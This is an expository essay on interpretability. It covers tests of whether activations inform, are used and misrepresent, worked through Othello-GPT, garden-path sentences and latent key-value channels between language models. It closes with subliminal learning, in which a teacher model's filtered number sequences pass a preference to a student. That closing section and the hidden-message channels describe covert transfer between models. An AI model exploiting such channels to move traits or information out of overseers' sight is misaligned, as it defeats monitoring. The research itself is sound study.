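Harding cuts a network in two at some layer, as we did earlier to get a sender and a receiver, and examines the activations h at the cut. The researcher chooses a task, a measure of how good an output is for that task, and a property Z of the inputs, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb.

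To test for Information, the researcher trains a probe to predict Z from the activations and checks it on new inputs. The probe's loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct label. A low loss guarantees that the activations and the property share a good deal of information, because

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) ≥ H(Z) − loss,

where H stands for entropy. In the corridor game, the best possible probe that sees only the message has a loss of 0.5 bits, which gives the 0.31 bits we found before.

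The later layers might not use the information a probe has found. To test for Use, Harding proposes an "ablate" intervention, which changes the activations so that probes for Z become less certain while probes for other properties give almost the same predictions as before. If the network was using the information, its output should get worse in an expected way. Suppose a model is continuing "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If we remove the information about whether the subject is singular, the two probabilities should become roughly equal. If the model switches to "was" instead, we have probably disturbed something else.

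The test for Misrepresentation uses a "modify" intervention, which pushes the probes' predictions about Z towards an answer we choose and again leaves other properties alone. Harding calls the intervention "correct" when that answer is the true one. If a "correct" intervention improves the output in an expected way, the activations had misrepresented Z.

These tests use probes as stand-ins for the later layers, since nobody knows how those layers read the property. Strictly, each intervention has to work on every probe that could plausibly resemble those layers and leave every other property intact, which no experiment can check. Harding suggests training several probes and controlling for the properties that appear in rival explanations, and accepts that evidence for a representation comes in degrees.

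### A noun taken for a verb

Harding imagines that developers have trained the language model BERT to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and that it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". Someone suggests that BERT treated "waltzes" as a verb.

We first train a probe for parts of speech. Suppose it does well on new sentences but gives "waltzes" a 90% chance of being a verb. Next, we take sentences that BERT classifies correctly and change the activations until the probe gives noun and verb equal probability. If BERT uses this information, it should now make more mistakes, mainly on sentences whose grammar depends on the words we changed. Finally, we return to the sentence with "waltzes" and push the activations towards "noun". If BERT now gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the suggestion was right.

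The suggestion could fail at any of these steps. If the probe's output was already "noun", the activations at that layer were probably correct and the mistake arose later. If the output was "verb" but the correction made no difference, BERT may have rejected the sentence for some other reason, such as the unusual phrase "danced waltzes across".

### The same tests for messages

The first two tests have counterparts in research on emergent communication. Probing activations is much like measuring positive signalling, and intervening on activations is similar to intervening on messages to measure positive listening. The third test has no standard counterpart. To create one, we would have to find wrong messages, replace each with the message the code uses for the actual state, and see whether the reward went up. Eccles and colleagues came close when they overrode the channel in Treasure Hunt,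 but they sent one symbol throughout and did not identify which messages were wrong.

| Criterion | Test inside a network | Counterpart for messages | Corridor game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Probe | Positive signalling | Message and corridor share 0.31 bits |
| Use | Ablate | Positive listening, for example CIC | Random messages lower the average payoff from 5 to 3.75 |
| Misrepresentation | Correct | None in standard use | Replacing m1 with m2 when the corridor is clear raises the payoff from 2 to 6 |

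Harding's test for Use is stricter than CIC. The inverted mover's actions depend on the messages as much as any mover's could, but it fails the test because random messages would raise its average payoff from 2.5 to 3.75.

The correction in the last row gives the mover a fact the camera could not have supplied. It amounts to applying Birch's repair of the camera one message at a time.

### Is the third criterion necessary?

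Some philosophers would drop the requirement that a representation be able to misrepresent. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for representations of truth, since a model that represents truth can always assign a claim the wrong truth value. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success at a task, so misrepresentation on its own doesn't explain failure. In the earlier example, m1 was false nine times in ten, and the pair still benefited from using it.

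Harding's test avoids that objection because it requires that removing a particular error improve a particular output, which links the error to the failure. The objection would be decisive if the test required only that error be possible. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives a similar example. A network has to judge whether two pairs of faces match in the same way, and one part of it represents whether the second pair shows the same expression. If that part registers "same" for two different expressions, the error helps explain why the network gives the wrong label.

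The test can also help to decide between possible contents. For example, the early truth direction that Poulis and colleagues found may represent truth but misclassify "The city of Paris is not in Australia", or it may correctly track whether the city and the country belong together. We can push the activations for this sentence towards "true" and ask the model whether the sentence is true. If the direction represents truth, the answer should improve or stay right. If it represents belonging together, later layers should treat Paris as being in Australia and apply the "not", so the model should answer that the sentence is false.

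But a correction might improve the output even if the network never used those activations to represent the property, because the correction feeds the right answer into the network. The third test is therefore good evidence only when the first two have succeeded.

### Does a probe find the property or learn it?

A probe is a trained model, so it might work out the property itself from other information in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. For example, a probe for parts of speech could learn that "walk" is usually a verb, even if the network had worked out nothing about the word's role in the sentence.

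Hewitt and Liang propose a control task. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might always count as an adjective, and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The probe can only succeed by memorising them. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. When predicting parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as probes with an extra layer, and more selective.

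One weakness of the method is its assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. It reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, only about 20 points below its score on real parts of speech. That made it the least selective of the probes compared, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The objection seems right, because the probe needs a word's identity to match it to its label, and that identity comes from the activations.

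Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying works more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well from position alone. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 comparisons, by an average of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

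The worry is especially clear in arithmetic, where a probe that can read two numbers might add them itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that probes could often recover the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one. The paper argues that if the probes were doing the arithmetic, they should predict the answer as well as they predict the numbers that go into it, but they predicted it less well. This is some evidence against the worry, but a probe that did the arithmetic badly would show the same gap. The second test answers the worry better, because if changing what the probe reads changes the network's behaviour in the way expected for that property, the probe's own skill can't be the explanation.

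### The Othello experiments

The best-known work to combine the two tests is on Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to continue lists of Othello moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves without showing it a board. Its first choice of move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. Memory can't explain this, because another version, trained without any of the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, still made only 0.02% errors.

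Probes then classified each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes with an extra layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time on the trained network, but about 25% of the time on an untrained one. This control shows that the probes could not recover the board from just any encoding of the moves.

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe classified a chosen square as having a different disc. They had to repeat the edit at later layers, because the network partly restored the original board after a single edit. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both missing and extra moves as errors. Across 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edits. On 1,000 boards that no legal game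 could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

In Harding's terms, these are modify interventions that replace a correct state with a wrong one. The edited network outputs moves that fit the edited board and may be illegal on the real one, so we know how an error in this state would affect its moves. The experiments do not show that the network's own rare mistakes come from such errors.

The linear probes failed because of how Li and colleagues had described the squares. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%, and adding one vector at each layer was enough to flip a disc, with 0.10 errors on average. A probe may therefore fail only because it was trained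 to detect the wrong property.

Nanda and colleagues also found that late in a game, the network often computed the legal moves at a layer before the one where the whole board became readable. Editing the network's board representation still worked in these positions, with 0.112 errors. The network probably has more than one way of finding legal moves, so it may not always rely on a representation that it can use.

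Chess models show why the third test is needed. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) describes a model that makes legal moves 99.8% of the time, and a linear probe can read the board from its activations. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) searched for move sequences that lead chess models to make illegal moves, then sorted the errors by type. Only two types, one of which was moving a piece from an empty square, clearly came from a mistake about the board. When a model moved a rook diagonally, it might have been wrong about where the rook was, or it might not have learned how rooks move. Correcting the board inside the network and checking whether the move became legal would help to decide between these explanations.

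These results may not extend to ordinary language models. According to *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), models that read about objects moving between boxes tend to work out a box's contents when someone asks about it, rather than keeping a full record up to date as Othello-GPT seems to do with its board.

### Correcting a wrong state in a language model

Researchers corrected activations before Harding named the procedure. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes an early experiment on an LSTM, an older type of language model. Researchers used a probe to read from the activations whether the verb should be singular or plural. When they used the probe to change the activations, the model chose the correct verb form more often.

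The closest real case to the waltzes comes from garden-path sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". A reader first takes the deer to be what the man hunted, and has to give this up at "ran". Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, looked for internal features that favour one reading or the other. When they removed the ten that most favoured the wrong reading, a small model's accuracy on comprehension questions about sentences of this type rose only from 70.9% to 72.9%.

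Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, measured the effect on later text instead. Ding gave a model the garden-path sentence about the deer, followed by a fragment such as "While the nurse washed the baby", and measured how strongly the model preferred to read the baby as the object of "washed". The garden-path sentence increased this preference about three quarters as much as a sentence in which the deer really was the object, so the abandoned reading was still affecting the model.

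A language model computes its activations for "the deer" before it gets to "ran", and does not revise them afterwards. Probes could identify from such activations whether a noun phrase was a subject or an object with 96% to 99% accuracy. Ding then replaced the activations for "the deer" with those from a version with a comma after "hunted", where the deer is clearly the subject. On average across nine models, 37% of the effect remained. In the two largest, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, an estimated 1% or so remained, though the uncertainty allows for up to about 20%. Replacing the activations for "ran into the woods" left the effect almost unchanged overall. Most replacements of the activations for "the deer" with those for the same words from another context, where the model had also read them as an object, left it almost unchanged too. This suggests that the wrong reading caused the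 effect, and that replacing activations does not by itself reduce it.

This is good evidence that the activations misrepresent the deer's role and that the model uses them, but it falls short of Harding's third test in two ways. First, Ding measured whether the activations influenced later text, not whether they helped the model give better answers. Second, replacing all the activations for a phrase changes everything they carry, not just its role. Ding also tried shifting the activations only along the direction that separates objects from subjects. This worked better than shifting them along random directions in just three of seven models, so the probe had found only part of what the model used.

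Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, checked whether answers improved. They gave models a list pairing nouns with action words, followed by distracting material, and then asked which action went with one of the nouns. The pairs were new each time, so a model could not know them from training. With eight pairs, picking an action from the list at random would be right 12.5% of the time. On questions the models got wrong, a probe recovered the right action about 32% of the time.

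With six pairs, whenever the probe and the model disagreed, they then added a vector to the activations, pointing from the average activations for the model's answer to the average for the probe's. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 16.8 percentage points on average. In Pythia-1.4B it went from 32% to 75%. Random vectors of the same size corrected between 2% and 18% of wrong answers. The method also turned some correct answers wrong, in the worst case 36% of those a model had originally got right.

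These repairs do not show misrepresentation. The vector points to the right action only if the probe has already found that action, so by the probe's reading the activations were correct and the later layers failed to use them. But Ravulapalli and colleagues also tried pushing towards the correct answer whatever the probe read. In Pythia-1.4B this repaired 94% of wrong answers, compared with 67% when they followed the probe. The two pushes are identical whenever the probe is right, so nearly all the extra repairs must come from cases in which the probe read a wrong action. In those cases, correcting a wrong state gave a better answer, which is what Harding's third test requires.

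Because they changed the activations at the last position before the answer, they may only have made the model more likely to say a certain word, without changing what it represented about the noun. A better test would be a follow-up question that used the pairing in another way, such as asking which noun goes with the action.

The later layers can also be at fault in a more lasting way. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines models that judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and finds that later stages of training change how a model reads out what it represents. One of its methods gives the same sender a different receiver by joining the early layers of a model from one stage of training to the late layers of that model from another stage.

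Many attempts to change a model's output predictably by swapping part of its activations fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested swaps for whether a column of an addition receives a carried 1, using problems where swapping the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. On 64 pairs of problems, the best-fitting swap produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for one version of the model and 12.5% for another. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) tested whether a model uses the intermediate sum a + b to reach an answer. Swapping the part of the activations that encodes the final answer changed the output as predicted in 90% of pairs, but swapping the part for a + b did so in 0.3%.

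Even a highly accurate probe may do little to help correct a model's errors. Basu (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, reports probes that separated hazardous from harmless cases with a score of 0.982, 53 percentage points better than the model's own output, but four methods of intervention corrected at most a minority of the errors. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found a signal that shows when a model's reasoning has gone wrong. Using this signal to choose among several attempts was no better than choosing at random, and the paper concludes that the signal does not cause the errors. Ravulapalli and colleagues point out that such studies used other tasks and other ways of intervening. Still, across all this work, researchers can read far more from activations than they can show that the network uses.

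### Activations that never occur naturally

An intervention can put a network into a state that no input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant et al., 2025) finds that a wide range of methods do this. The divergence is harmless if later layers ignore it. But the unusual state may activate a hidden pathway, producing the predicted behaviour through a mechanism the network does not normally use.

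Suppose the mover would also detour if it received a third message, m3, that the scout never sends. If we sent m3 by accident while trying to send m1, the mover would detour as expected, and we would wrongly take this as evidence about m1.

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing each intervention with random changes of the same size, to check whether any disturbance would have had the same effect. This comparison does not rule out a hidden pathway in the chosen direction. Copying activations from a real input, as Ding did, is safer, although Harding notes that we then have to assume the network represented that input correctly. The combined activations can still be unnatural, because the copied ones and the rest come from different sentences.

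The best reply is to predict something detailed. A hidden pathway could easily flip a yes-or-no answer in the right direction, but it is much less likely to produce nearly the exact set of legal moves on 1,000 impossible Othello boards. This reply is weaker for most studies of language models, which check a single word or digit. It is weaker still if researchers search so freely for the part to change that they could make almost anything fit. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds that in a real network nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason, so any method for identifying them is difficult to check.

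### Can a text predictor be wrong?

The last doubt is about whose standard determines what counts as an error. One speaker in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on an internet forum, considers a language model that writes that the earth is flat. We call this false, but we would also call an encyclopedia article false if it made the same claim, and the article is wrong only by its readers' standards. The model may be doing well by its own standard, because its job is to predict the next token and the text may continue that way.

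The argument is sound for some contents and fails for others. A text predictor can be wrong about the text. If it parses the deer as the object of "hunted", or misplaces a disc on the Othello board, its predictions will be worse, and correcting its internal state should improve them. A commenter on the dialogue proposes a similar standard for perception. An observer who takes a cow for a horse at night is mistaken because they will expect to see a horse when someone turns on a light.

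Harding's test gives different results for different tasks. Suppose a model is continuing an essay by someone who believes the earth is flat, and we push its activations towards "the earth is round". Its predictions will probably get worse, so for text prediction there was nothing to correct. If its task is to answer questions truthfully, the same push should improve its answers, and the original state was a misrepresentation. Likewise, in the corridor game, when a shadow causes an m1, replacing it with m2 raises the payoff from 2 to 6 if the reward depends on the corridor, but lowers it from 6 to 0 if an engineer sets the reward by looking at the camera image.

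Harding lets the researcher stipulate the task to avoid having to settle which task gives the network its function. *Representation in large language models* objects that this makes claims about representation less general, since we can then say what an activation represents only relative to a task. That is a real drawback, but the alternative is to find one task that is the network's own, and training may not single one out. Stating the task also makes a claim easier to check. For example, "This activation misrepresents the shape of the earth when the model answers questions" predicts that a particular change will improve particular answers, which anyone with access to the weights can test.

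## Do the hidden messages between language models say anything?

When we cut one network in two, the boundary between sender and receiver is never quite clear. Some recent systems avoid this problem by using separate language models that exchange latent messages, which consist of activations (internal vectors) instead of text. When a model writes a word, it discards most of what it had computed about the alternatives, and designers hope that sending the vectors will preserve that information.

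A latent message can be a sequence of hidden states, which are a model's activations for each token at some layer, or a few compressed vectors that a small trained network computes from those activations. It can also be a key-value cache. As a model processes text, it stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every token at every layer, and uses them when it processes later tokens. If we load one model's cache into a second copy of the same model, the copy continues much as if it had processed the text itself.

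Zou and colleagues built LatentMAS, which passes caches between copies of one model. They report an average gain of 2.8% over a version that communicates in text, and credit it to the "latent thoughts" in the cache. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, show why a gain in accuracy doesn't establish that these thoughts are responsible. They gave Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, 500 medical exam questions. It got 64.2% right without a cache, 75.2% with the cache of an agent that had processed the same question, and 74.8% with a cache from a different question. Part of the improvement came from formatting. Without a cache, the scoring program could not read 554 of the model's 2,500 answers over five runs, compared with 34 with the right cache.

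### Sending another example's message

The most useful test in this area compares how well the receiver does with the right cache and with one made for a different question. The two are equally well formed, so if the receiver does better with the right one, it must be using something specific to the question.

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) builds a set of measures around this test and applies the test to LatentMAS with two models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The receiver gets no message, the sender's message about the current example, the sender's message about another example of similar length, or a message it generated itself with the same amount of computation.

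| Measure | What Zhang and Emu compare |
|---|---|
| Positive signalling | The message and a fact about the sender, here whether its own answer is right |
| Positive listening | The receiver's predictions with the current message and with none |
| Causal influence of communication (CIC) | The receiver's predictions with the current message and with another example's |
| Content-attributable gain | Accuracy with the current message and with another example's |
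| Self-substitution gap | Accuracy with the current message and with a self-generated one |

This version of CIC compares particular messages, whereas the original averages over every message the sender might send. Zhang and Emu define positive signalling but report no results for it. The measures of accuracy matter most here, because they allow us to split the overall effect of a message into two parts:

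(current − none) = (another example's − none) + (current − another example's).

In the corridor game, the mover averages 5 points with the scout's messages and 4.5 without any. With messages from other rounds, which contain no information about the present corridor, it averages 3.75. The overall gain of 0.5 therefore combines a loss of 0.75 from receiving unrelated messages with a gain of 1.25 from the content of the right ones. The effect of content is larger than the overall gain because the mover does worse with the wrong message than with none.

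Zhang and Emu found a similar pattern on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They also used ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and MATH-500 (competition maths problems). The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| | Examples | Overall change | Kept with another example's message | Due to example-specific content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | 100 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
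| GSM8K, 8B | 60 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | 80 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 40 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500, 4B | 60 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | 40 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

For the 4B model on GSM8K, the 95% intervals for both parts exclude zero. Both signs reverse for the 8B model, but that result comes from 60 problems in two runs and may be due to chance. The MATH-500 figures come from a single run. The 4B model gained 15 points there by solving nine more problems, and the interval for the content part runs from 0.42 to 12.50. For the 8B model, the interval for that part includes zero.

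The self-substitution gap tests whether a second agent was needed. For the 4B model on GSM8K it was −2.00, with an interval that includes zero, so the receiver may have done just as well with a message it wrote itself. For the 8B model on MATH-500 it was +10.00, with an interval from 2.50 to 20.00. A message that model wrote itself was therefore no better than none, though the sender's message for a different problem added about 8 points. The benefit came from the sender, but little of it seems to have been specific to the problem being solved.

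The part that survives replacement can still depend on content, although Zhang and Emu sometimes describe it as independent of content. In the corridor game, the loss of 0.75 occurs only because the mover acts on the content of the wrong messages. The loss of 6.17 points on GSM8K could likewise come from misleading content, or from a foreign cache disturbing the receiver regardless of what the cache contains. We need a well-formed but irrelevant message to separate these two explanations.

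### Facts that only the sender has

Cheng and colleagues included such a message. They generated lists of four made-up facts, each linking an invented name to an invented signal word. The sender saw the list. The receiver saw only a signal word and had to pick the name that went with it from four options, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. They used the LatentMAS relay as released, without further training, and tested 500 questions in each of three runs. Qwen3-8B gave these results:

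| Cache that the receiver got | Correct answers out of 500 |
|---|---|
| From the right list | 500 in every run |
| From a list that could not answer the question | 117 to 126 |
| From another question's list | 53 to 60 |
| All zeros | 8 to 11 |

The cache clearly carries the facts, and the receiver uses them. The third row is stronger evidence of this than the first. With another question's cache, the receiver did much worse than guessing, because about 64% of its answers were the right answer to the other question. With the irrelevant list, only 21% to 23% of answers matched in this way. The other question's cache therefore led the receiver to a particular wrong answer rather than just disrupting it.

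The right cache also far outperformed the irrelevant one in four other models from three families, and when Cheng and colleagues put the facts into short prose paragraphs. On ordinary benchmarks, however, whether the cache matched the question hardly mattered. From five runs of 500 questions each, they concluded that any effect of the match was smaller than 2.8 points for every Qwen3 model they tested.

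These larger samples help us judge Zhang and Emu's results. For the 4B model on GSM8K, Cheng and colleagues found 92.4% accuracy without a cache, 90.8% with the right one and 89.2% with another question's. The overall change of −1.6 points combines a loss of about 3.1 from adding another question's cache and a gain of about 1.5 from using the right one instead, which is the content effect. Both effects have the same sign as Zhang and Emu's, but the content effect is less than a third as large. For the 8B model the content effect was 0.00, with a 90% interval from −0.98 to 0.98, so the reversal looks like noise. The two audits used different questions and settings, so they need not agree exactly.

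A cache can have content for a receiver that doesn't need it, just as an eagle alarm can for a monkey already in a bush. When the task is an ordinary maths problem, the receiver can read the problem for itself, so we shouldn't conclude from such a task that the cache has no content. When Cheng and colleagues gave the receiver the list of facts as text along with the cache, it answered all 500 questions correctly whichever list the cache came from.

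It is less clear that the content consists of "latent thoughts". LatentMAS also has a mode that discards the cache entries for the text and keeps only those for the vectors a sender generates while thinking. In this mode, accuracy fell to about 3.5%, whether the receiver got the right cache or a wrong one. This suggests that the facts had travelled in the entries for the sender's text, which the receiver was in effect reading. But only about 19% of the answers were readable, so something more general had gone wrong as well.

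The receiver uses any cache it gets as a record of the present list, and by that rule the cache swapped in from another question is false. That cache was accurate about its own list and became misleading only when the experimenters delivered it to the wrong receiver. In the same way, a recording of a beaver's tail slap would be false if we played it at a safe pond.

This shows that error is possible, but not that senders ever err on their own. Mistral-Nemo-12B would be a good model to check for such errors, because it answered 84% to 86% of the questions correctly with the right cache but nearly all of them with the list as text. Harding's test would be to find the failures in which the cache had a fact wrong, correct that fact and see whether the answer improved. In the other failures, the receiver would have misread a correct cache.

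### A channel trained to carry the answer

In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) trained a channel between two models instead of relaying an existing signal. A diffusion language model starts from masked text and revises it repeatedly until an answer appears. While both models are still revising, a small network compresses the sender's state into four vectors of 128 numbers each, and another feeds them to the receiver. Gazzaev and colleagues trained only these small networks and left the language models unchanged.

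In the synthetic task, they divided chains of two to four facts between the agents. The receiver answered 8.6% of questions correctly without a message, 72.9% with the right message and 9.3% with a message from an example with a different answer. When they changed a fact on the sender's side, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases and chose the new correct answer in 72.9%. This last figure equals the accuracy with the right message, probably because the changed examples were part of the test set. The result is still good evidence, since the receiver's own input stayed the same and only the message could have carried information about the change.

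They then used QASC, a set of science questions with eight options each, where the answer depends on combining two facts. Each agent got one of the facts and four distracting statements. On 1,000 questions, accuracy was 72.6% without messages, 80.8% with the right messages and 46.8% with messages from another question. The right messages therefore raised accuracy by 8.2 points over no messages (95% interval 5.7 to 10.7). The effect of content, measured as the difference between the right messages and those from another question, was 34.0 points (30.7 to 37.2).

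The 8.2-point figure measures how useful the messages are. The other 25.8 points are the harm done by the wrong message. That harm is still evidence that the messages have content, because a prefix that merely put the receiver into a better general state would not lower its accuracy so far when it came from the wrong question.

It is harder to tell what the QASC message represents. It may convey the sender's scientific fact, or it may only mean "the answer is option C". The second reading is possible because Gazzaev and colleagues trained the message to preserve the label of the correct answer, and the sender could see the question and all eight options. The replacement test can't distinguish the two readings, because every substitute came from a question with a different correct label. It would help to take the substitute from another question whose answer was also C, because a message about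 the label would then still work, while a message about the fact would not.

Another task needs messages in both directions. One agent knows which of ten slots to look up, and the other has the table of codes but doesn't know which slot matters. With two exchanges, the first agent gave the right code every time, compared with 9.8% of the time without messages. A single exchange just before the answer gave only 10.8%, because by then the agent with the table had no chance to use the request. The first message in this task resembles one of Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations, because it both describes which slot the question is about and directs the other agent to look there. On QASC, where neither agent has to wait for the other, one late exchange scored 87.8%, compared with 80.8% for four early ones.

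### Does it matter whether anyone trained the channel?

If content requires a function that comes from selection or learning, the trained channel seems to have a clear advantage. Its messages have the form they do because training rewarded messages that preserved a slot, a code or an answer label, and training also fitted the receiving network to use those messages. This also gives us a definite standard of error, since a message that preserves the wrong label fails to do what it was trained to do.

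The LatentMAS relay passed on the facts perfectly, although nobody trained it to send anything. It could do this because pre-training used the error on later tokens to adjust the weights that produce the keys and values for earlier ones. Each cache entry is therefore a signal that training shaped for later use in the same network. The relay only gives that signal to another copy of the network. Since the copy shares the original's history, both the relayed cache and the receiver's way of reading it have a function.

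Training a channel for one task narrows what its messages can be about, whereas the entries in a cache keep whatever content they had in the original model. The dispute over whether a text predictor represents the world or only text therefore applies to caches too. We can avoid that dispute for the made-up lists, because the facts in them existed only in the text.

Training a channel doesn't guarantee that it transmits anything, either. C2C, a system by Fu and colleagues, uses a trained network to translate one model's cache into a form another model can use. In the version Cheng and colleagues tested, the receiver answered 114 to 117 of 500 questions correctly with the right cache and 104 to 126 with another question's cache. They found no sign that the facts had been transmitted, though a cache of zeros did much worse than either. C2C may well work better with other pairs of models or other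 material. KVComm, which copies only some layers of the cache, fell in between, with 31% to 33% correct against 22% to 23%.

Supervision limits what we can learn about the origin of meaning. Gazzaev and colleagues chose what their messages should preserve, whereas the sender and receiver in the urn game had to find a code for themselves. Gazzaev and colleagues say plainly that they have not shown a language emerging.

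### Numbers exchanged during games

Agents might develop a code without any training if we tell them to communicate. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, had pairs of language-model agents play four classic games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent had a cooperative or a selfish personality. Before acting, each sent the other ten numbers of up to three digits. Neither was told what the numbers should mean.

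The numbers were far from random. In single games, each model's five most common numbers made up between 65% and 100% of what it sent, and the most common were usually payoffs from the game. In Snowdrift, where mutual cooperation pays 3 and successful defection pays 5, the most frequent exchange was a row of 3s from the cooperative agent and a row of 5s from the selfish one. The first agent then cooperated and the second defected. Results from Stag Hunt count against translating the 3s as "I will cooperate". In that game, GPT-4o's cooperative agent sent the same row of 4s in 18 games and got the same reply, then cooperated in nine and defected in nine.

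Buscemi and colleagues tested whether an agent's action depended statistically on the most common number in the message it received. In single games, the dependence was significant in 21 of 60 tests, compared with none of 53 when a computer program supplied random numbers instead. They take this as evidence that receivers are sensitive to the messages, but not that the agents share a code.

Even the first conclusion needs more support. The second agent wrote its message after reading the first agent's. If the first agent sends 3s when it is about to cooperate, and the second agent copies them, the first agent's action will depend statistically on the message it received, even if it ignored that message entirely. The comparison with random numbers from a program doesn't rule this out, because those numbers can't produce the pattern, but swapping in a message from another game would. Also,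 23 of 57 tests were significant even when the agents had only been told to write random numbers, with no mention of communicating.

Noise can also affect behaviour, so a message can matter a great deal just by being present. With random numbers from the program, two cooperative agents running on Mistral Large cooperated about 60% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with at least 85% in every other condition.

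There is little reason to think these numbers have functional content. There is no evidence that both players did better because of them, and no feedback from the games changed the models. When the same pair played repeatedly, the messages became more uniform, but the agents could see their earlier messages and may just have repeated them. A 3 may still refer to a payoff of 3, since the instructions had already given the number that meaning.

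### Number sequences that pass on a preference

The hardest case is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and which at first looks like a perfect hidden message. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. A "teacher" model instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers. The experimenters remove anything that refers to owls and train a "student", a copy of the same original model, to produce such sequences. The student then says "owl" more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

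Blank and colleagues found that the instruction acts on the teacher roughly like a steering vector, a fixed vector added to its activations. The vector changes what the teacher says about animals and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student that learns to imitate those numbers ends up with a similar vector and therefore a similar preference. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing, students trained on the numbers picked up almost none of the trait. Students also learned meaningless vectors that Blank and colleagues had chosen at random.

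The effect is easily lost. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied students trained with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of added weights, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on whether the student was tested with the same instructions used in training. One student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with the same instructions and in 0.9% with different ones.

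Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer in a small model when they trained all its weights, so "artifact" is probably too strong. They also found transfer between models that started from different weights and were trained on data in a different order, but it was usually much weaker. Among the students that beat every control, the typical rise in the probability of the animal was 35.3 points when teacher and student were the same model and 0.8 points when they differed in both starting weights and data order.

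Tang and colleagues then replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn independently at random, keeping only how often the teacher used each number. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in several versions of Pythia, a small model, and 5% to 36% in OLMo, a family of larger models. So in Pythia, much of the signal is in how often each number appears across thousands of examples, rather than in any single sequence.

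If the numbers have content, the obvious candidate is a statement like "I love owls". *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing teachers that loved something with teachers that hated it. Students of a teacher that loved cats named a cat as an animal they love in 42% of answers, and students of a teacher that hated cats did so in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The numbers had passed on the subject of cats but mostly not the teacher's attitude. Attitude did make a difference for the colour crimson, which students named as a favourite in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it and 3% when the teacher hated it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that such training often raises the probability of related traits as well as the teacher's own.

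The next table sets the number sequences beside the other cases.

| | Information | Use | Possible falsity | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relayed caches, facts only the sender has | Yes | Yes | Yes, a swapped cache leads to the answer it supports | From pre-training |
| Relayed caches, ordinary benchmarks | Probably | Little or none found | Not tested | From pre-training |
| Trained channel between diffusion models | Yes | Yes | Yes, a wrong message does worse than silence | From training the channel |
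| Numbers in games | Some, about personality | Association only | Not tested | None shown |
| Subliminal number sequences | Yes, about the teacher | They change the student in training | No clear standard | None for passing on the trait |

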